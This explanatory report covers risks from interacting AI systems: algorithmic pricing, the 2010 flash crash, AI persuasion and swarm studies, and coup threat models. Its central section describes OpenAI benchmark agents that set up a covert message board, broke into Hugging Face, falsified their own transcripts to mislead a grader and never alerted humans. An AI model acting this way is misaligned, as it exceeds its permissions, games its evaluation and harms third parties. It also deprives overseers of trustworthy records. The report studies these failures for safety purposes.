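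The rule seems to have made petrol more expensive in the short term. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) estimates that average petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no clear change for diesel. The study covered only the two weeks before and after the change, during an energy crisis, and had no unaffected stations for comparison. The result is still plausible, because under the rule a station that cuts its price can't raise it until the next noon, while its rivals can match the cut within minutes. This may have made undercutting less attractive.

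### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Programs can also do harm in a market where no one colludes or gains from high prices. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes. It quickly recovered most of the loss and closed down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

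A single large sale had put pressure on American share prices. A trader wanted to protect an investment in shares by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology reports in *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* that the trader used a program with a target of selling 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. The program sold all 75,000 within 20 minutes. FOW reports in *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* an early finding that one firm had sold but not bought between 2.32pm and 2.51pm.

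Because the program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, trading among other programs could make it sell faster. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program tries to sell 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth among themselves and the volume doubles, the program tries to sell 18,000 a minute, even though there are no new buyers. Its designers may have assumed that heavy trading meant plenty of demand.

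Staff of the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their findings that September. They described two liquidity crises, one in the E-mini and the other in individual shares. *Liquidity* is the ease with which people can buy or sell without moving the price. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* outlines how important traders withdrew and some shares changed hands at absurd prices because hardly any serious offers were left. *SEC-CFTC Issues Report on May 6, 2010* (2010) reprints several lessons, including that selling programs and trading algorithms can quickly drain a market of liquidity when they interact, and that high trading volume does not prove that a market is liquid.

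The crash is the clearest case in these records of a group of programs doing damage that none of their owners wanted. It was partly foreseeable, because anyone who inspected the selling program could have seen that it ignored the price, which was dangerous for such a large order whatever the other traders did. But they could not have learned from the program alone how much the others would amplify its selling or how soon they would withdraw.

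Prices began to recover just after a short automatic pause in E-mini trading, and American regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far in a few minutes. A pause gives people time to check what their programs are doing and return with new offers. Exchanges can impose one because the trades pass through systems they control.

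## Agents running on live networks: incident reports and logs

Unlike most trading programs, the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could write and run code, use the internet and message each other. They also left records of most of what they did. OpenAI, which was running the agents, published a technical report on the attack on 26 August. The same day, two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate account after examining the records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone came to organise a joint attack.

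### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with one task and no permitted way to contact the others. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

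Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Each task required the agent to use one particular weakness in a program, but in some programs using that weakness could not complete the task. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one of the others.

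On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents through an internal service they all used, and asked them for ideas. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle the company's datasets and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

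Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. Most of the leading agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

### How the agents divided the work

An agent's role seems to have depended largely on its remaining budget, the amount of computing it could still do before it had to finish. About ten hours after the board opened, its founder met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and handed over its notes so that the newcomer could continue the research. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator.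 But it never controlled the whole board, and its share of all assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July as other coordinators became active.

Agents with small budgets often became test subjects. Some experiments could ruin the run of the agent that tried them, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little time left. One agent agreed to a risky experiment, reasoning, "We should obey collective." When it later hesitated, another agent told it that its task was already lost and that the results could save hundreds of others. It then appears to have decided to go ahead.

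Wijk and colleagues interpret this behaviour as altruism towards other agents, and they saw no agents take help while avoiding shared work. But several volunteers thought they had almost no chance of passing their own task, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one series of experiments cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task greater than the benefit to the group.

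The agents also invented rules as they ran into problems. To avoid damaging shared files, they named an owner for each job, announced "holds" and gave others a chance to veto a plan. When the owner of one file stopped responding, a teammate checked how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and took over after nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well when another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step and treated silence as consent.

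Personal mailboxes spread much as letters did in the naming game, without a leader imposing them. The first known mailbox, created on 9 July, never received a message. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the main list had become too long to read easily. Other agents then began copying it. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents started signing their messages with a cryptographic key. At least 19 agents posted keys, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

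### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the benchmark's grader worked. Within hours of opening the board, the agents had found a general way to work out the correct answer to any task. But they had also read the research paper about the benchmark, and concluded from it that an automated grader would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way.

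Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when recruitment was at its peak. The model labelled 97 of them as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labelled the grader as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or earlier records as the main motive for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail, and the categories overlap, since an agent could read an earlier attempt to find out how the grader had judged it. Theft of solutions may still have been a motive, but the figures suggest that OpenAI's account leaves out the more common one.

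Two-thirds of the 100 agents also showed interest in credentials or computing infrastructure that the group could share. Wider access was useful for passing a test, so the agents didn't need any larger ambition to be interested in it.

The agents wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had found their answers, and hundreds of them broke into a company's systems partly to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. The mistake was hard to correct because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not normally tell the others whether it had passed. The board's founder also passed the belief on to its successor. Most of the agents were copies of one model, so they were likely to misread the same paper in the same way.

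### False entries in the records

Many of the agents looked for ways to falsify their records because they expected a grader to read them. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, each of which records one agent's reasoning and actions. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering, or around half under looser criteria. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the agent succeeded in falsifying the record. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed some cases that the investigators found by other means.

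All the false entries they found were small, obvious tests. They found no case in which an agent erased an earlier entry or used false entries to hide a large part of its work, though they acknowledge that successful tampering would be hard to detect. The agents wrote that they were developing the technique to mislead the grader, so the tests were at least preparation for deception, even though a test that nobody is supposed to believe is not deception by the strict definition.

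The agents rarely wrote about deceiving people and made little effort to conceal their reasoning, which would have exposed the plan to any grader that read it. However, some described harmful changes to Hugging Face's code in innocent-sounding terms, which could have misled an employee.

OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Those transcripts may differ from the logs OpenAI means, or its statement may cover only tampering during training. In either case, investigators can't treat a record as reliable evidence if the agent it describes could change it.

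### The agents that refused

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their instructions. One continued anyway, reasoning that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused outright, after it concluded that another agent's activity was malicious. A different agent kept using its illegitimate access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

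Ethical objections could still stop an action. One agent considered emailing a researcher to request access to a private dataset, and asked the board for permission because the email might be manipulative. Another agent vetoed the plan, and the first one obeyed. The vetoing agent used the same name as the one that had found Hugging Face login details and shared them with the group, so the same agent seems to have objected to manipulating a person while helping to break into a company.

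Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined it. Up to about 50 did not, but some of them may have been busy with their own tasks rather than refusing to take part.

No agent warned a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not part of their task, and others thought they had no way to do it but did not look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. Objections were much more common in the DeepMind swarm. OpenAI could give its agents a clear way to contact a person, but agents that never looked for one might not use it.

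### How much of this was emergent

OpenAI's account shows that training had prepared the agents to work together. Earlier reports, such as Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), made it seem that the agents had decided on their own that they would reach their goal faster by cooperating.

OpenAI trained the internal research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. More generally, it trains its leading models to start a small number of helper agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool left notes in shared systems, sometimes just as a memory aid. Agents that found these notes inferred that others were present and began to communicate, and training then reinforced this behaviour. In one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication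 stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, became much more common.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has described the intended part of this training in interviews. According to Understanding AI, he said the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to achieve goals together. He also said that earlier reasoning models, which had learned to think alone, were distracted by incoming messages and seemed to prefer working by themselves. If so, language models do not start cooperating on this scale just because they can message each other.

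There had also been some earlier signs that agents were using improvised channels. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking others to upload a missing file. Later that month, an internal team noticed activity on a message board. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised board, but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the board's significance at the time.

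The word "emergent" therefore fits some parts of the incident better than others. OpenAI deliberately trained the models to cooperate and accidentally reinforced their use of unofficial channels. But nobody designed the system of coordinators, recruiters and vetoes or chose Hugging Face as a target. Testing one agent on an impossible task might have revealed that it would cheat, but could not have shown how hundreds of agents would divide up the cheating.

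There is also good evidence that the group could do things its members could not. Wijk and colleagues believe that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached some of the group's milestones. A single agent cannot learn from an experiment that ends its own run, but a group can if the agent sends the result before the run ends. The attack is therefore a plausible case of what Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency, at least in the sense of new abilities. The evidence for new goals is weaker, because most of the agents were still trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them.

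### How reliable the investigation is

The investigators themselves give the most detailed criticisms of the investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The seven questions they agreed on with OpenAI did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI responded. They could not run the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. They state that none of the removed information was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

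The investigation also covered a limited period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. The investigators give the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agents continued to break into parts of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, which the investigation did not cover.

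Greater access changed what the investigators found. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. These covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. By the third visit, the collection had grown to about 1,300 transcripts and covered just over 90% of the activity on the board. To check this, the team tried to trace 100 random messages to their authors. They traced 99 to an agent in the collection, and for 93 of those they found the exact action. They discovered only on this last visit that some agents had successfully falsified their records, which was one of the most important findings.

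The team's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts is harder to correct for. The team relied on it because many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. It may also have made the group look more impressive or better organised than it was. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

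These problems affect the figures on motives more than the message counts or the evidence of the break-in. The motive figures depend almost entirely on the model's judgement, whereas the team counted messages mainly with simple text searches, and Hugging Face detected the break-in independently. An investigator could test the motive figures by having another company's model label the same transcripts and having people check a random sample.

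*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's own report for including almost no direct quotations of the models' reasoning and for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. The lack of quotations matters most for the account of training, because the outside investigators did not examine training and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The evidence that training encouraged the agents to cooperate therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI and its employees. OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events, which is hard to reconcile with its own finding that agents had been using improvised channels since May.

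### What one incident says about frequency

The records show that a large group of agents can organise an attack without instructions from a person, and they include most of the steps. They do not show how often this happens. Even within this incident, the rate depends on which agents are counted. Most agents never took part, as only about 1,200 of the "tens of thousands" used the message board (6% if there were 20,000 agents, 2% if there were 60,000). But more than 90% of the agents already established on the board when the attack began joined in.

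These rates also come from unusual conditions, in which the agents had impossible tasks, very large budgets and reduced safeguards. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had more computing power for reasoning. The investigators' transcripts cover only agents that came into contact with the board, so they do not show how many others gave up on an impossible task.

OpenAI later tested how much its normal precautions would have helped. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software it uses in its products reduced the models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100, but OpenAI's report does not state the rate before or after. If 5% of agents had attempted a break-in without the precautions, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 2,000, or ten in a group of 20,000. Those few may do much more damage if they can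 recruit others, so a company would also need to test whether the precautions stop agents from joining an attack already under way.

The attack was not the only sign of such behaviour. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have reportedly done so too. More cases make it less likely that this was a fluke, but a database of cases is not enough to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Companies would also have to report how many groups of agents they ran without an incident, under what conditions, and how thoroughly they searched the records.

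Another problem with public networks of agents is that people may be behind what the agents appear to do. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, readers can see a post but not the instructions behind it. An agent could have produced a post calling for rebellion on its own, or its owner could have asked for it as a joke. The clustering that Hashemi and Macy found on Chirper.ai could likewise partly reflect the personalities that people had given their agents. In the OpenAI case, investigators had the agents' original tasks and reasoning, and could trace almost every sampled message to its author. Without such records, researchers can describe how accounts on a public network behave but cannot tell how much of the behaviour comes from the agents.

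## Studies of people who deal with AI systems

Researchers cannot tell from logs of agents' activity on a network whether the people who read the agents' posts became more divided, more alike or both. *Systemic Risks*, a chapter on AI safety, describes the fear that people who never know whom to trust will retreat into "ideological enclaves", because anything from outside might be a sophisticated lie. The opposite fear is homogenisation, in which everyone comes to write and think alike.

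Researchers can measure the *gap between groups*, the difference between their average beliefs. If one party's supporters rate a policy at 30 out of 100 on average and the other's rate it at 70, the gap is 40 points. *Trust across groups* is how much members of one group expect the other to treat them fairly, which researchers can measure with surveys and games played for money. *Variety* is how much opinions or texts differ across a population, for example how widely ratings spread around the average or how many distinct ideas a hundred essays contain.

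Evidence that AI can change minds does not show whether it will widen or narrow the gap between parties. Suppose the gap starts at 40 points. If one AI system moves everyone up by 10 points, the gap stays at 40. If each party has a system that moves its own supporters 10 points further from the other side, the gap grows to 60. If each system instead moves the other party's supporters 10 points closer, the gap shrinks to 20.

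### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In their first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information.

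| Human persuaders | Points of agreement gained, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before a second attempt, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

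AI's lead depended on how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains much of AI's advantage.

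The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching increased the number of claims in the debaters' conversations by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies that coached debaters made only about five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims and was no more persuasive.

The accuracy of the partner's claims mattered less than their quantity. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, competing campaigns could leave people with different false beliefs as easily as with different opinions.

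AI also won over more of the people who initially opposed a position. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. AI's lead was larger among people who started with low agreement than among those who already mostly agreed, partly because the latter had less room to move. A single AI system that argued the same case to everyone might therefore bring opinions closer together. Driving people apart would require rival systems that each spoke mainly to their own side, which the study did not test.

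In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, even though the canvassers' company had raised funds for the charity for seven years.

### Whether the effects last and reach people

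Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

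A single conversation months before an election would therefore achieve little. A campaign could hold its conversations in the final week or repeat them, but no one has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

It is also hard to get strangers to talk politics with a machine for 14 minutes without paying them. This limits what a campaign's bots can do but matters less for general-purpose chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people already use every week, sometimes to discuss politics. Those chatbots usually are not instructed to promote a policy, so their influence is likely to be less deliberate than in the experiments.

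### The claim that AI swarms could fake a consensus

Someone who wanted to influence a community could also surround its members with fake peers. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, defines a *malicious AI swarm* as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

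1. Language models make it cheap to run thousands of convincing personas.
2. The personas join online communities and imitate how their members talk.
3. They express the same view in different words, so their agreement looks independent.
4. People take their cues from what their peers seem to believe, so some adopt the view and repeat it.
5. When people realise that much of what they read may be fake, they trust less of it and withdraw into private groups.

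Suppose 40 people comment on a plan for a new road and 12 of them (30%) support it. If 20 personas each add a supportive comment, 32 of the 60 comments (53%) are favourable, and a new reader would think most commenters support the plan when most of the real people do not.

Schroeder and colleagues warn that a swarm of AI agents could make people more alike by spreading one view across many communities, or keep communities apart by telling each a different story. The result would depend on what the swarm's operator wanted.

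The evidence is strongest for the step about cheap content. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that language models would learn from them. Wack and colleagues (2025) found that a state-backed campaign published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility. The step about peers has some support from experiments in which a committed minority overturned a group's convention. However, players in those experiments earned money by matching each other, and people rarely earn money by matching each other's political opinions.

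The swarms themselves are still a forecast. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of AI use:

- People use AI to write, translate or vary political messages.
- People direct a set of AI personas with different identities.
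- Agents adjust their messages and targets together, with less supervision.
- Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute the work themselves.

They expect mixed operations first, with AI supplying volume and translation, and people supplying judgement, local knowledge and trusted accounts. The attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can coordinate without human direction, but those agents were trying to pass a test, not win over a community.

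During the 2016 American election campaign, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and Eady and colleagues (2023) found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The *Science* article attributes part of this to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI would reduce. But a swarm that wrote ten times as many posts for the same small audience might not have much more effect. It would have to reach new people, and platforms can make that harder by checking who is behind an account.

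About 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, so most Africans would not encounter a swarm directly. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that those who are online include many journalists, officials and religious leaders, who could repeat a false consensus on the radio or in person. Language models also work less well in many African languages, which makes convincing personas harder to create but also weakens the tools for detecting them.

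### How people treat each other when AI is involved

AI could also weaken the ties between people without changing anyone's opinions. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 people drove small robot cars over the internet in pairs. The two cars set off towards each other on a single road. Each driver earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the other end quickly. A driver could give way by leaving the road, which cut the car's speed by 75%. If neither gave way, the cars crashed. Over ten rounds, the fair way to earn the most was to take turns giving way.

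Some pairs had full control of their cars. Others had automatic braking, automatic steering or both. The braking stopped the car once before an obstacle, and the steering swerved the car at the last moment. Half the pairs could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Assistance | Rounds in which drivers took turns, without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
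| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without assistance, a driver who always goes straight risks a crash and so has a reason to yield. Automatic steering removes that risk and turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two farms. Both drivers go straight, both cars swerve, and both lose time. Drivers with automatic steering also rarely sent messages, since they had little to agree on. They were less courteous while it was on, but they also crashed less.

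To see whether the effect lasted, Shirado and colleagues had 15 more pairs drive five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it. They report that the damage to reciprocity persisted. Christakis (2023), in *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI*, adds that people took turns less often and crashed more when they later drove without assistance. He blames automatic braking as well as steering, but in the main experiment braking made drivers more likely to give way. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, and these drivers had less practice avoiding collisions by hand, which could explain some of the crashes.

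A later experiment with 240 people supports the main finding. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared physical robot cars with virtual ones. The physical setting encouraged people to communicate and reciprocate, but automatic steering made them more self-interested, which outweighed that benefit.

Bots that pose as people can help or harm a group. Christakis describes an experiment in which 1,024 people in 64 groups could contribute to a shared good. More than 60% contributed at first, but a few bots that gave nothing eventually ended cooperation. Cooperative bots made people more generous. In another experiment, 4,000 people in 230 groups had to choose colours that differed from their neighbours'. Bots that occasionally made mistakes helped the groups succeed by moving people away from solutions that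 worked only locally.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports much smaller effects in a similar contribution game. People gave about 40 to 50 tokens at first and about 30 to 40 by the end, with little difference between groups that supposedly included an AI and those that supposedly did not. It also mattered little whether the bot always contributed, copied others or gave nothing. Players received only anonymous feedback about the whole group, so they could not tell who was failing to contribute, which may be why a bot that gave nothing did less damage.

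Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review this field in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* and conclude that AI has no consistent effect on cooperation. People often cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine. In one experiment cited in the review (Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, 2019), bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but lost this advantage once players learned they were playing with bots.

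Acting through a machine can also make people less honest. Christakis describes experiments at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in which participants reported dice rolls. About 5% were dishonest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with 88% when they could delegate the task to an AI agent that could decide to cheat for them. Yasseri and colleagues also cite work in which delegation encouraged people to help others, so the effect depends on the task and on what using the machine lets people avoid.

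### Writing and thinking alike

Training language models to give helpful, inoffensive answers tends to narrow their range of ideas. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, cites Padmakumar and He (2024), who found that language models can imitate many styles but produce less varied ideas than people do. People who use the same models also write texts that resemble each other in wording and meaning.

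Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model moved their own stated views towards the model's. A model can thus affect beliefs even when its user has asked only for help with writing. Still, people who produce similar texts do not necessarily think alike, since someone can let a chatbot word a complaint without changing their mind about the problem.

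Whether this makes a whole society more alike depends on who uses which model. If everyone uses the same one, their views may converge. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also cite Buyl and colleagues (2026), who found that models reflect their creators' ideological commitments. If each political camp chose a model that matched its outlook, the same influence would make people within each camp more alike and could push the camps apart.

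Competition might partly solve the problem of homogenisation, because companies that want AI to make scientific discoveries need models with original ideas. That pressure is weaker in government communications, legal work and everyday conversation, where people often prefer safe and predictable wording. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) adds that developers increasingly train new models on text from existing ones, which is another source of sameness. The review concludes that much is still unknown about how strong homogenisation is and how to counter it.

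### More alike and more divided at once

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat homogenisation and the hardening of existing beliefs as separate dangers. They are the first two of seven threats to democratic and social systems:

- Belief homogenisation: people who rely on similar models draw on a narrower range of arguments and ways of describing a problem.
- Belief reinforcement: assistants that adapt to their users make existing views harder to change.
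- Congested bureaucracy: cheap AI-written comments, appeals and complaints overwhelm the officials who must read them.
- Epistemic flood: plausible falsehoods cost much less to produce than to check.
- Unauditable authority: AI-assisted decisions become too numerous and opaque for anyone to review.
- Normative centralisation: governments that buy AI systems also adopt values chosen by the developers.
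- Power concentration: people lose influence over institutions that no longer depend on their work or participation.

An assistant can reinforce a person's beliefs because it can answer their particular doubts, remember earlier conversations and learn what pleases them. Developers partly train assistants on users' approval, which can reward flattery over correction. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, but the researchers argue that the incentive remains.

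Homogenisation and reinforcement can happen together because homogenisation affects how people express and frame their views, while reinforcement affects how certain they are of them. Two neighbours might use the same polished phrases and framing in a dispute over housing, even as their assistants make them more certain of opposite conclusions.

Opinions alone can show the same pattern. For two groups of equal size, the total variance in opinion (the square of the standard deviation) is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between their averages. Suppose the groups average 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 15 inside each. The total variance is 15² + 10² = 325, so the overall standard deviation is about 18. If the averages then move to 35 and 65 while the standard deviation inside each group falls to 8, the total variance is 8² + 15² = 289 and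 the overall standard deviation is 17. A survey that reported only the overall standard deviation would make people look slightly more alike, although the gap between the groups had grown from 20 points to 30.

Researchers therefore need several kinds of data from the same people.

| What to measure over time | Expected if AI mainly homogenises | Expected if AI mainly reinforces |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments people use in their own words | Fewer distinct arguments, even between opponents | Little change in the overall range |
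| Gap between opposing groups | Stays the same or shrinks | Stays the same or grows |
| Willingness to change a view after seeing good evidence against it | Little change | Falls |

A good experiment would randomly give some people an assistant that remembers and adapts to them, others the same assistant without these features, and a third group no assistant. After a year, researchers could compare the groups' beliefs, writing and trust in people who disagree with them. If people's arguments became more similar in both groups with an assistant, but only those with the adaptive one became harder to persuade, both threats would be real and would have different causes.

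### Other causes of division, and AI that helps people agree

Random assignment matters because people were divided long before chatbots existed. A classic study of the 1940 American presidential election found that the media mostly strengthened views that voters already held. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that recent fears about online "filter bubbles" were exaggerated, since people's face-to-face networks are more politically segregated than their online reading. Politicians and parties spread much of the disinformation themselves. If polarisation rose in the same years as AI use, that would therefore be weak evidence that AI caused the rise.

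AI can also be used to reduce division. Yasseri and colleagues cite Igwe and Durrheim (2024), who found that artificial agents placed in groups can reduce people's favouritism towards their own group and encourage them to help outsiders. They also cite an experiment by Traeger and colleagues (2020) in which socially expressive robots improved the conversation among the people on their team.

Conversations with AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that talking to an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but in 2026 they found that language models could also persuade people to believe such theories. The effect depends on the AI's goal. Guzman Piedrahita's group suggests that an assistant with information about its user's values could explain an opponent's case in terms the user would find persuasive. However, a company that depends on keeping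 users happy may have little reason to build one.

Some platforms look for common ground without trying to change anyone's mind. Participants vote on short statements, and software groups people with similar voting patterns and highlights statements that several groups support. Suppose one camp has 60 members and another has 40. One statement gets 60 votes, all from the larger camp, and another gets 55, 33 from the larger camp and 22 from the smaller. The first statement would win a simple count, but the second is a better starting point for an agreement because 55% of each camp supports it. This method is harder to flood than an open comment page because writing more text brings no advantage. AI personas could still vote, though, so the organisers would have to check that each participant was a real person.

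## Scenarios, bargaining tests and expert judgement on the concentration of power

Citizens who distrust each other may find it harder to stop a few people from taking control. Nobody has yet observed interacting AI systems concentrating power across a whole country, so the case that they could rests on argument and on tests of small parts of that argument.

Researchers describe three main routes to concentrated power. A few people might command so many obedient AI agents that they no longer need the cooperation of staff, soldiers or officials. People with more or better agents might keep coming out ahead in their dealings with everyone else. Or firms and governments that replace people with AI might outcompete those that don't, until institutions no longer depend on people, even though nobody seized power. Most experiments study the advantage of having better agents, because it is easy to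 make a strong model bargain with a weak one.

### Ruling without people's cooperation

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign and employees can talk to the press. During the Watergate scandal in 1973, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. Advanced AI could remove this check roughly as follows.

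1. AI systems become better than top human experts at planning, hacking, weapons design and administration, and robots become able to replace soldiers.
2. Armies, governments and AI companies replace many of their staff with these systems, partly because their rivals are doing the same.
3. Whoever controls the systems makes them loyal to one person or a small group.
4. That person gives an order that human staff would have refused, and the systems carry it out.
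5. Strikes and civil disobedience have little effect, because AI can do the strikers' work.

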